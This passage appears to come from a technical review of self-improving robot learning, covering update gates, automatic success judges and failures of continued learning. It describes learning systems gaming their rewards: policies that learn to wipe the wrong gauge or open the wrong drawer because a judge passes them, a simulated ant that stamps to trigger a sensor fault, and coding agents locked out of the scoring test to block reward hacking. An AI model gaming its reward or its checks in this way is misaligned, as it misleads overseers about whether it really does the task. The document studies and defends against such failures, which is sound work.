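A small minimum weight ensures that the robot still sometimes practises tasks it has mastered. If the robot were choosing between opening the drawer (90% success), putting a cube in the bowl (60%) and hanging up the mug (50%), the weights would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so it would practise hanging up the mug half the time. After each attempt, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after and returns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. This number is used as the reward and to update the task's success rate.

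The arm's main policy is π0.5, which the team first adapted with 400 human demonstrations and then froze. A small second network learns limited corrections to its movements. Before each action, a critic compares the two options:

use the corrected action, if critic(corrected) − critic(original) > threshold

use the original action, otherwise

This critic gate checks single actions, so it isn't an update gate. The correction network keeps changing during practice, and new versions run on the arm without being tested first. The gate also relies on the same critic that trains the corrections, so if the critic overrates a bad correction, the gate will probably let it through.

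The success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs. People judged 20 attempts at each task in every run, so the final figure is based on 800 attempts, a large number for a physical robot. Versions without the critic gate, or without the preference for weak tasks, improved much less.

The figures on how often the arm needed help come from one run that Fang and colleagues call representative. In six hours the arm made 456 attempts, and people had to step in 30 times. In 21 cases the arm had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two an object lay out of reach. The team counted an intervention only if practice couldn't continue without it. More than 93% of the attempts needed no help, but the longest stretch without an intervention was 48 minutes, so the arm would have stopped practising within an hour if left alone.

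The training ran on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, but FIND almost certainly also needed an internet connection. Its vision-language model was GPT-5.6 Terra, and the paper cites OpenAI's documentation for the online service that gives developers access to that model. The model took about four seconds to choose a task and under three to judge an attempt. If the connection had failed, the arm would have received no new tasks or rewards.

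A model running on local hardware would remove this dependence. The team also tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, which chose possible tasks nearly as accurately (93% against 96%). But its replies would have added more than 40 seconds to each attempt, and such a model is probably far too large for a robot's own computer.

### Agents that write the practice routine

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026), language models also did much of the researchers' work. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, controlled up to eight stations with two robot arms each. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in its slot and cutting a zip tie.

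The agents first wrote programs to reset each task and check the result. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, set the required accuracy and speed, and assessed the code. To reset the graphics card task, the program finds the slot with a camera, pulls the card out while checking its grip, and carries it to a parking position. Resets usually place the arm just before the hardest step, so it practises the insertion rather than the approach.

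The team then locked these programs, so the agents could rewrite the training code but not the test that scored it. This blocks an obvious route to reward hacking. The agents read research papers, changed the training method, ran trials on the arms and kept what worked. The grippers could apply only a limited force, so a misaligned pin made the arm stall rather than break something.

Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on several tasks, but they counted a trial as a success if the robot managed the task within eight retries. A robot with a 44% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in eight tries 99% of the time. The tries weren't independent, since the robot could respond to its last mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. Still, 99% with retries isn't comparable to FIND's 71.9%. The pin task also required 50 successes in a row. A policy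 that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing that test on any one run, and an agent that keeps testing gets many chances to pass.

Each ENPIRE station trained and ran its policies on its own workstation, without a shared cluster, but the system still used the internet. Its agents were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, running in their makers' coding tools with unrestricted internet access, and the stations shared code through an online repository.

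The reset program, success check and training recipe that the agents produce are ordinary software, so they are easier to take underground than the agents themselves. Designers could develop them online before delivery, and an isolated robot could then use them to practise. Xiao and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the resets would have to handle scenes the agents never saw.

### Human corrections and shared data

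Some of the most impressive results with robot arms rely on people for more than resets. π*0.6 (2025) describes Recap, a training method from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. A robot first learns from human demonstrations. Expert operators then watch it work and take over by remote control when it makes a mistake, which shows it how to recover from its own errors. It also learns from attempts that nobody corrects.

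Recap trains a value function, a model that predicts how many steps remain until the task is finished. If a robot making espresso picks up the filter holder at a bad angle, the failure may appear only when it tries to insert the holder into the machine. The value function can identify the grasp as the mistake because the predicted number of remaining steps rises at that point. Recap labels each action as better or worse than expected and trains the policy on all of them. When the robot is in use, the policy is given the "better" label so that it produces actions of that kind.

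Physical Intelligence reports that its robot's speed and success rate at making espresso both more than doubled. The robot learned from both corrections and uncorrected practice, and the reported gain doesn't show how much each contributed. The company argues that corrections fix obvious mistakes but can't make a robot fast and consistent, partly because a person won't always see the right moment to step in. In one demonstration, the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. This is strong evidence that the finished policy was reliable, but the robot had learned that policy before the demonstration.

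AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) adds data from other robots. AgiBot, a robot manufacturer, trained one policy for eight tasks, including brewing tea, mixing cocktails and restocking groceries. Its two-armed robots upload records of their successes, failures and human interventions to a shared store. A central computer trains the policy on the combined data and periodically sends the new version to every robot. AgiBot reports that the robots succeeded more often than with earlier training methods, particularly on tasks lasting three to five minutes, which they also finished faster. But comparing training methods doesn't show how much the shared data or the interventions contributed.

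ENPIRE gives a rough idea of how much a group of robots helps. Using eight stations instead of one cut the time to solve the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and the block task from about five hours to two. The block task therefore took about 16 station-hours with eight stations, compared with five for one. In these trials, a single station was slower but used robot time more efficiently. A group that meets different objects in different places should gain more from sharing than eight identical stations in one laboratory did.

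### Testing an update before adopting it

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents ROBO-COP, which has a built-in update gate.

In ROBO-COP, the vision-language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes short programs for the robot. Each program can use scripted movements or hand a step to a learned policy, which is again π0.5. The system keeps notes on what worked. It also saves successful steps as training data, even when the attempt failed overall. For example, it can save a good grasp from an attempt in which the robot later dropped the cup. Once at least 30 attempts have supplied usable steps, a language model may decide to retrain the policy.

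Retraining always starts from the original π0.5 and uses all the data collected so far. A new version can therefore lose a skill that an earlier update had added. The new version goes through a trial period of up to 25 attempts, with the old one ready to take over. ROBO-COP adopts it only if it meets three conditions:

- The success rate during the trial period is at most 10 percentage points below the old version's recent rate.
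- For each skill added by an earlier update, the share of calls that run to completion has dropped by at most 10 points. The system skips skills with fewer than five calls.
- A language model reviews the records and confirms that the new policy itself performed the skills it was retrained for.

The review matters because the old policy or a scripted movement can still complete an attempt after the new policy has failed. If fewer than five attempts used the new policy, the system discards that policy because there is too little evidence to judge it. The gate can reject a policy early, but it never adopts one before the trial is complete.

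An update can also make the robot's notes outdated. If the robot follows advice in its notes not to use the policy for grasping red blocks, it may never discover that the new version can grasp them. ROBO-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each decision, so that the robot can check it in later attempts.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the system on ten simulated tasks. Each version had 100 attempts at a task to learn from, followed by 50 test attempts from new starting positions.

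| Version | Average test success |
|---|---|
| Policy never changes | 64.8% |
| Retrains every 30 attempts and adopts every result | 65.8% |
| ROBO-COP, with the gate | 73.8% |

The gate rejected five of 12 new policies. On four tasks it rejected the first new policy, and on three of those four, the version that adopted every new policy ended up worse than the version that never changed. This suggests the gate stopped some harmful updates.

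The 9-point average gain is uncertain because each version had only one learning run per task, so differences between runs could account for much of it. More than half of the gain comes from one block-sorting task, where the fixed-policy version fell from 61% success while learning to 6% in the test. Without that task, the average gain is 4 points. ROBO-COP scored below the fixed-policy version on three of the six tasks where it adopted an update. On a can-stacking task, ROBO-COP finished 30 points ahead even though the gate had rejected both new policies. Both versions were using the original π0.5 by then, so this gap must come from their notes or from chance.

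The physical trials covered three tasks, with 50 attempts for learning and 20 for testing. Average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from one task, emptying a lidded pot, where success rose from seven of 20 to 14 of 20 after an update. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. On another task the gate rejected the update, and on the third the system never triggered retraining. When the team forced an update on the third task and skipped the gate, success was 20%, compared with 40% for the original policy.

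ROBO-COP would not work on an isolated robot as it stands, because people reset the physical scenes and it uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model that Google provides over the internet. The gate's numerical checks, however, would run on almost any computer.

### How many trials a comparison needs

A trial period of 25 attempts is short. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60% of the time, so a new one needs at least 13 successes in 25 to meet the condition on overall success. A policy whose true success rate is 20 percentage points lower would pass about 15% of the time, and one 10 points lower would pass half the time. An equally good policy would fail this condition about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used only ten attempts in the physical trials, and with that few, a policy 20 points worse would pass about 37% of the time. The other two conditions should catch some of these mistakes, but they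 rely on even fewer observations or on a language model's judgement.

A more reliable comparison takes far more trials. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. The designers want at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The standard formula gives

trials per policy = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

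Here 0.85 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Each policy needs 199 trials, so the comparison takes 398 trials, or about 13 hours at two minutes each. Because the formula squares the difference between the success rates, smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes about 686 trials per policy, or nearly 46 hours in total.

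An arm on a bench could finish the shorter comparison in two days. The mine robot makes one trip per shift, so at three shifts a day it would need more than four months to test two policies on whole trips. By then its knee would have worn further, and the first month's results might no longer apply.

Designers can reduce the number of trials, though not by much if they want the same reliability. If the gate only checks whether a new policy is worse, a one-sided test needs about 157 trials per policy. Testing single skills helps more, because a robot that opens ten gauge covers on each trip produces ten results instead of one, although results from the same trip may resemble each other. Designers can also adopt only large improvements, which take fewer trials to confirm, but they would then reject many small gains.

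### Levels of self-improvement

These systems differ in what they change and in how much people help. In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues sort such systems into six levels.

| Level | What the robot changes without human help | Where its performance improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that lasts | Not applicable |
| L1 | The models or programs it uses to do a task | The same task |
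| L2 | Its procedure for improving, as well as its models or programs | The same task |
| L3 | The models or programs it uses to do a task | Other tasks |
| L4 | Its procedure for improving, as well as its models or programs | Other tasks |
| L5 | Its procedure for improving, as well as its models or programs | Other tasks, with independent evidence that each new procedure works better than the last |

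Two tasks count as different only if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking it up from the top of a cabinet, but taking it out of a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot also has to open the door.

Any system whose lasting changes depend on human corrections or labels stays at L0, however well it performs, so Recap and AgiBot's system belong there. FIND seems to fit L1, if rescuing dropped objects doesn't count as helping it learn. ENPIRE's agents rewrote the training code for pin insertion and improved at the same task, which fits L2. The levels measure independence from people, not from a network. Zhou and colleagues count an outside training server or language model as part of the system if the improvement procedure uses it, so a robot could reach L4 and still stop learning if it lost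 its connection.

The survey separates the update gate from an independent evaluator, which measures the robot's performance and which the learning process can neither read nor change. The gate is part of the improvement procedure, so at the higher levels the robot may revise it. If the gate were used to approve its own revisions, it could become easier to pass without the robot getting any better. The evaluator therefore assesses changes to the gate and scores the robot after each update, using its own tasks and scoring rule.

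FIND's human judges nearly filled this role. They scored attempts that the learning process never used, and their final figure of 71.9% was close to the vision-language model's 70.4%. ROBO-COP's gate is less independent, because Gemini 3.8 Flash writes the robot's programs, decides when to retrain and reviews the new policy.

For the mine robot, designers could store the evaluator's tests on a separate chip that the learning software can't access. The evaluator would still depend on the robot's cameras, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both the evaluator and the learning software. The survey's approach also relies on someone outside the system, and nobody is underground to do this work. That person would add tests as the robot takes on new tasks, and would either score earlier versions again or keep some tests unchanged so that old and new results stay comparable.

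Zhou and colleagues find that no system in their survey has yet shown recursive gain, meaning that a revised improvement procedure produces better improvements than the one it replaced. A rising success rate isn't enough to show this, because the robot might just have collected more data. Researchers have to start the old and new procedures from the same robot state and stored experience, give both the same budget, and compare the resulting robots on several tasks. One robot working alone can restore its old weights and data for such a test, but it can't undo the wear on its knee or the changes to the tunnel floor since the first procedure began.

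## Tests of automatic judges of success

A robot that practises alone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If it judges wrongly, it learns the wrong behaviour, and its update gate may approve that behaviour. The mine robot with an arm, for example, would have to judge whether it had wiped the right gauge clean.

### Three ways to score an attempt

Direct sensors are the simplest option. A switch on the gauge cover's hinge shows whether the cover is open, a weight sensor in the gripper shows whether the robot still holds its cloth, and the current in the arm's motors rises when the cloth presses on the glass. Reading these sensors takes almost no computing, but none of them can detect whether the glass is clean.

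A hand-written check combines measurements by fixed rules. For example, it might count a wipe as successful if the cover opened, the cloth pressed for three seconds and a small program could then read the gauge's needle. Engineers can test such a check line by line, and it runs easily beside the controller, but it covers only what they thought of. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a program can use positions to compute an object's distance, but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness.

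A learned reward model takes video and an instruction, such as "wipe the left gauge clean", and returns a score. It can judge things that are hard to write as rules, but it can misread the scene or ignore harm that the instruction doesn't mention. *Position* (2026), a paper on training such models with examples of bad behaviour, describes a robot that topples a bowl while moving an object towards its target. A model that scores only progress could reward this behaviour.

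Learned reward models also need by far the most memory and computing time. One with eight billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, half the memory of the 32 GB Jetson Orin. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this size, running on a workstation graphics card, took 0.34 to 0.41 seconds to score progress or completion and about seven seconds to compare two images and write out the reasoning. A robot's own computer would be slower. It could make one judgement at the end of a minute-long attempt, but it could not score every step at 20 steps a second.

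### How leading models scored

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot videos. Most public robot recordings show successes, so a judge that approved everything would do well on them. The team therefore turned some successes into failures by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They cut other videos short, before the task was finished. They also added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people scored robots' natural successes and failures.

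Each model gave an attempt a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The final benchmark has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked each example. The team also trained two judges, RoboReward 4B and 8B, on about 45,000 other examples.

| Model | Average error, all examples | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 points | 0.77 |
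| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The top five models in this table all did worse on RoboArena's natural attempts than on the benchmark as a whole. The overall ranking may also overstate the accuracy of two of them, RoboReward 8B because it was trained on examples made by the same process as the test, and GPT-5 mini because the people checking the test saw its reasons for accepting each label.

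Lee and colleagues then used three judges to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks that its starting policy rarely completed. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward 8B and the person could be due to chance on either task. Gemini's poor result on the monkey task is harder to dismiss, because Google trained this model specifically to understand robots. In one recording it gave 5 out of 5 although the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. It also gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled the drawer open and 5 out of 5 to one that had left the drawer shut. When the team asked it to describe the video of the shut drawer, it described the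 gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The model seems to have described what usually happens instead of what the video showed.

RoboReward's weights are public, so a robot could carry a copy. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was available only through a restricted online service.

### The same video with different words

A judge's score can also depend on the task's wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored each of 2,390 real-robot recordings from RoboReward's benchmark under several instructions with the same meaning. Language models wrote the variants, and three other models filtered out any that changed the task, leaving 21,673 variants. The study used only recordings, so no robot learned from these scores.

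The team counted how often the same recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). When the rewording replaced an action with a desired result, or the reverse, this happened to 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with RoboReward 8B. Within the same family, larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Written reasoning helped some models but not others.

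These figures overstate the risk for any single rewording, because a case counts as inconsistent if even one of several variants disagrees. For GPT-5.1, about 10% of individual rewordings reversed the original verdict. But inconsistency was associated with worse choices. When each model picked the best of 20 recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's picks had a true average score of 3.2, barely above random choice. Sonnet's picks averaged 4.0, although the two models had the same average error.

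Averaging scores over several phrasings reduced the contradictions but required more queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a four-billion-weight model with a penalty for scoring equivalent instructions differently. Its contradiction rate on the hardest rewordings fell from 20% to 5.7%, and it needed no extra queries in use. Because the mine robot's tasks rarely change, its designers could avoid much of this problem by testing several phrasings before delivery and keeping the best, though a fixed phrasing can still produce consistently wrong scores.

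### What the camera doesn't show

Newer models still make related mistakes. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best judges were useful for sorting finished attempts. The tenth of attempts that GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest contained about twice as many full completions as a random tenth would.

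Following an attempt from moment to moment was much harder. General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly well but often missed objects put in the wrong place, a mistake that looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. When one robot knocked over a bookshelf it was meant to fill, two of nine judges gave the attempt a higher score at the end than before the fall.

None of the judges could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still indicated progress. Extra cameras helped models designed to take several views. A separate check for a dirty lens or a blocked view would be easy to add to the mine robot, and the check should withhold the reward when the picture is unusable.

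### How 2% becomes most of the failures

A judge that rarely errs on ordinary video can still fail once a robot learns from it, like the distance estimate that was wrong only on one steel plate. Suppose the arm is asked to wipe the left gauge. In 10% of attempts it wipes that gauge, and 60% of those wipes leave the glass clean. In 2% it wipes the gauge on the right, which was already clean. In the other 88% it achieves nothing visible.

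Suppose also that the judge scores every attempt correctly except those at the right-hand gauge, which it always passes because it sees wiping and clean glass. Of every 100 attempts, 94 fail, and the judge wrongly passes two of these. That is a false-pass rate of about 2%, which would look excellent in a test.

Now let learning repeat each behaviour in proportion to how often it passes:

new share = old share × pass rate ÷ average pass rate

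| Round of learning | Attempts at the wrong gauge | Attempts that pass | Attempts that truly succeed | Failures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% | 39% | 58% |
| 3 | 48% | 79% | 31% | 70% |
| 4 | 61% | 84% | 24% | 79% |

The judge hasn't changed, but the robot now produces far more of the attempts that the judge gets wrong. The robot's true success rate peaks after the first round, while the judge's pass rate keeps rising.

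The result depends on the judge's errors being repeatable. If the judge passed a random 2% of failures, no behaviour could exploit the mistakes, and the robot would end up wiping the correct gauge properly. The same would happen if it learned to clean the correct gauge almost every time before the habit of wiping the wrong one became dominant. A test that reports only the average false-pass rate can't distinguish these cases.

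Wu and colleagues tried one round of this selection on real robots. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts, had a model score them, and retrained the policy mainly on the high-scoring attempts. With an ordinary vision-language model as the judge, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, but success at pulling out a tissue rose from 8% to 95%. With a version they had trained to score progress, success rose on all four tasks.

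### Learning to open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, measured this effect directly. They trained a policy that sometimes opened the middle drawer of a cabinet when asked, using fixed visual judges in simulation. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, but the judges didn't have this information. One judge was Robometer, a 2026 model that scores eight frames from each attempt. For comparison, the team trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task progress.

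They then ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm, without further learning. Each row with a hardware result is based on 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | – | – |
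| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. Success rose, and Robometer looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure fell to 54%, little better than chance, when the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. Most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise, which raised the overall figure.

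Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but discourages large changes from the starting policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(score ÷ β)

A smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it is compared with. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so both should become more common. In a rough calculation that gives every attempt its group's average score and sets β to 0.5, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%, close to the measured 27% and 25%.

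This gives designers a test to run before any learning. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label them by type of failure, and check whether any type outscores its competitors. The team needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The test was correct in all nine studies, and the team had made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat beside a similar decoy. The test correctly identified which one of three arrangements would make training backfire, and stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement.

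For an isolated robot, a test of the automatic judge is valid only for the failures the robot's policy produced before delivery. As the robot keeps learning, its policy may fail in a way the test did not cover.

### Training a judge on near misses

Training a judge on failures that look almost like successes can make it harder to fool. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran policies several times from the same starting positions and paired frames from successful and failed attempts. They trained a model with seven billion weights to choose the frame that showed more progress. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, it chose correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3 and 50% for guessing. On recordings of real robots, the two models scored 90.0% and 55.4%. A version trained only on successes was 26% less accurate at telling successes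 from failures.

The team then used the judge to choose between actions. The policy proposed several, a video model predicted the result of each, and the judge compared the predictions. Sudhakar and colleagues report that this raised success by an average of 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. Choosing among a few proposals exploits a judge's errors much less than training a policy against it does, so these gains don't show that the judge would stay reliable over long practice. Running a large video model before each decision would also strain a robot's own computer.

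### Remedies for a faulty judge

Using several signals helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If two judges each pass 2% of failures independently, both pass only one failure in 2,500. Two models that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent, and both may pass an attempt in which the robot wiped the wrong gauge. Extra checks also reject more good attempts. Three checks that each reject 5% of real successes would together reject up to 15%.

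Wu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on the sum of three learned scores. It succeeded 55.3% of the time, less often than the policies trained on each score alone, though the differences were small and each figure came from one trained policy. Adding scores also lets a high score cancel a low one, a problem avoided by requiring every essential check to pass.

A physical sensor is the most useful second signal because it doesn't share the camera's mistakes. In the gauge example, a hinge switch on the left cover would rule out every attempt in which that cover stayed shut. The robot could still open the left cover and then wipe the right-hand glass, so the switch would catch only some of the errors. Sensors can also break, and a learning robot might find ways to tamper with them.

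Strict rules can also deny reward to successful attempts. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object the instruction didn't name. This failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. They succeeded by putting the unnamed objects back in their original positions in the simulator, redrawing the final images and scoring those instead. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, compared with 24% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores. A robot in a tunnel can't easily do the same with real objects, so this method belongs in training before delivery.

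An independent evaluator with withheld tests could detect a faulty judge after delivery. For example, the designers could put a spare gauge at the dock with a light sensor behind its glass, and the robot would wipe it now and then. Detecting the fall in true success from 45% to 24% in the gauge example would take about 80 test wipes with each version of the policy, by the formula used for comparing policies. The test should also record which gauge the robot wiped, because in the drawer study success rose while attempts on the wrong drawer multiplied.

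Stopping training early limits the damage, but designers can't tell from the judge's scores when to stop. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer attempts increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase. Without a withheld test, the mine robot's designers could cap the number of updates before delivery, but they would be guessing where real improvement ends.

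## Experiments that expose failures of continued learning

A robot can get worse as it keeps learning, even with a perfect judge. A faulty sensor can inflate the robot's reward, new training can erase what it learned earlier, its neural network can become harder to train, its joints can wear, and someone can feed it false examples.

Researchers mostly study these failures in simulation, where they know the true objective and can compare it with the reward the robot received. They can also damage a simulated robot without harming any hardware, for example by removing a leg and restoring it a million steps later. But programmers have to write each fault into the simulator, and Zhou and colleagues point out that simulators only approximate contact and movement. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a failure can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it would happen to a real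 robot.

### Reward from a failing sensor

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, gave simulated robots sensor faults that increased their reward. One robot, a four-legged "ant", earned reward mainly for forward speed. On a real legged robot, hard footfalls can overload the motion sensor and make its speed reading too high. The simulation imitated this fault by giving the ant a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever that force passed 400 and the ant's speed passed 3.5. The bonus was worth at least 4,000 points in a single step, compared with fewer than five for normal running at that speed. A two-legged "half-cheetah" earned a similar bonus for running with its front end close to the ground, where an optical speed sensor would misread.

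A standard learning algorithm learned to provoke these faults. The ant trained this way also had a lower true score than an ant that never received the bonus.

The team's method, MCVL, screens new experience before the robot learns from it. If a reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicts, the program makes two copies of the robot's networks. It trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new record and one without. It then predicts how each resulting policy would behave, and scores the predictions:

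score = predicted rewards over the next n steps + γⁿ × (critic's prediction for the last situation)

This formula uses the reward model and critic the robot had before the new record arrived. The program stores the record only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the copy that wasn't. In the ant's case, the copy trained on the bonus learns to stamp. The reward model was first trained on random movements, which almost never trigger the bonus, so it predicts little reward for stamping, and the program discards the record.

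The long forecast was necessary. When the team compared the policy before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour changes, the critic already assigns it a high value.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In all seven tasks it did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, policies that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse, so the method still allowed learning. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual, on an eighth of a data-centre graphics chip.

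The team also tested a much simpler remedy, which did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after training it on the initial data, and the policy learned from the model's predictions instead of the sensor's reward. This matched the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in one grid world, and in one of the ten ant runs the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until its true performance collapsed. A frozen reward model is attractive for a robot with a small computer, but the policy can exploit the model's errors for as long as the robot keeps learning.

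The paper also proves a guarantee. If the score is always within ε of a policy's true value, the method rejects every record that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. When the predictions of movement are exact,

ε = (1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ) × (reward model's worst error) + γⁿ × (critic's worst error)

In the standard grid-world settings (γ = 0.95, n = 30), worst-case errors of 0.05 in the reward model and 1 in the critic give an ε of about 1. A record that lowers the score by up to 2 points can then pass, when perfect behaviour scores 20. The limit applies to each record separately, so many small losses could add up.

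Slow faults are a bigger worry for the mine robot. The method skips the check when the observed and predicted rewards are close, and the reward model keeps learning from the records it accepts. If a speed sensor drifted slightly every week, it might never trigger a check, and the reward model would gradually learn to treat the drift as normal. The experiments don't cover this case, because the simulated robots' false rewards were worth 50 to several thousand points at a time.

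The forecast also needs a model of how the robot's surroundings respond, and most of the tests used the simulator itself as that model. In one grid world, stepping into a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. A robot that learned its model through the faulty sensor would not have that information.

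### Forgetting and safety

A common remedy for catastrophic forgetting, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = loss on the current task + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task and θᵢ is its value now. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which measures how strongly small changes to it alter the probabilities of the actions the robot took in the old task. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only about 0.001 if its importance is 0.01. Learning therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little for the old task.

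The penalty needs little memory. For an actor the size of CogRun's, the old weights and their importance values take about 1.5 megabytes per remembered task. But the penalty protects the old policy's behavior whether or not that behavior was safe.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. Their simulated robots, a half-cheetah and an ant, had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, the researchers removed or restored some of the robot's legs. The table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting is the reward a robot had lost when it returned to a condition, relative to the reward it had gained by learning there. The safety cost rises with each step the robot spends above the speed limit.

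| Method | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: safety cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Forgetting penalty only | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Adjustable price on violations | 0.284 | 831 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| Forgetting penalty and fixed price on violations | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |

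With the forgetting penalty alone, the ant forgot less but broke the speed limit more. The increase in violations is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be chance, but the penalty clearly didn't make the ant safe. Forgetting here means lost reward, and the reward is for speed, so an ant that better remembers how to run fast also remembers how to exceed the limit.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to combine safety with memory. Their ant results are more favorable than that, because an adjustable penalty for violations gave both little forgetting and a low safety cost. The half-cheetah results support the conclusion better. Every method that kept its safety cost low, except the one they designed, either forgot at least as much as ordinary learning or learned poorly to begin with.

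Their combined method, in the last row, subtracts five points of reward for each unit of safety cost. It had the lowest safety cost on both running robots but did badly in a third test, where a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The arm succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary learning. Its safety cost was also lower, probably in part because an arm that rarely completes its task moves past the mug less often.

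The team also tried reducing the importance of weights that had contributed to violations, so that later training could change them. This made almost no difference to the safety cost, because it allowed the unsafe weights to change but did nothing to make them change.

An older experiment, *Trial without Error* (2017), shows that learned caution can be unstable. A program learned to play the video game Pong while a safety system blocked catastrophic moves. Even after the program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing such a move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The rate of attempts fell only when the researchers switched learning off. A policy that avoids danger also stops collecting new examples of it, which is one argument for CogRun's separate store of dangerous moments and for never retiring the backup controller, however rarely it acts.

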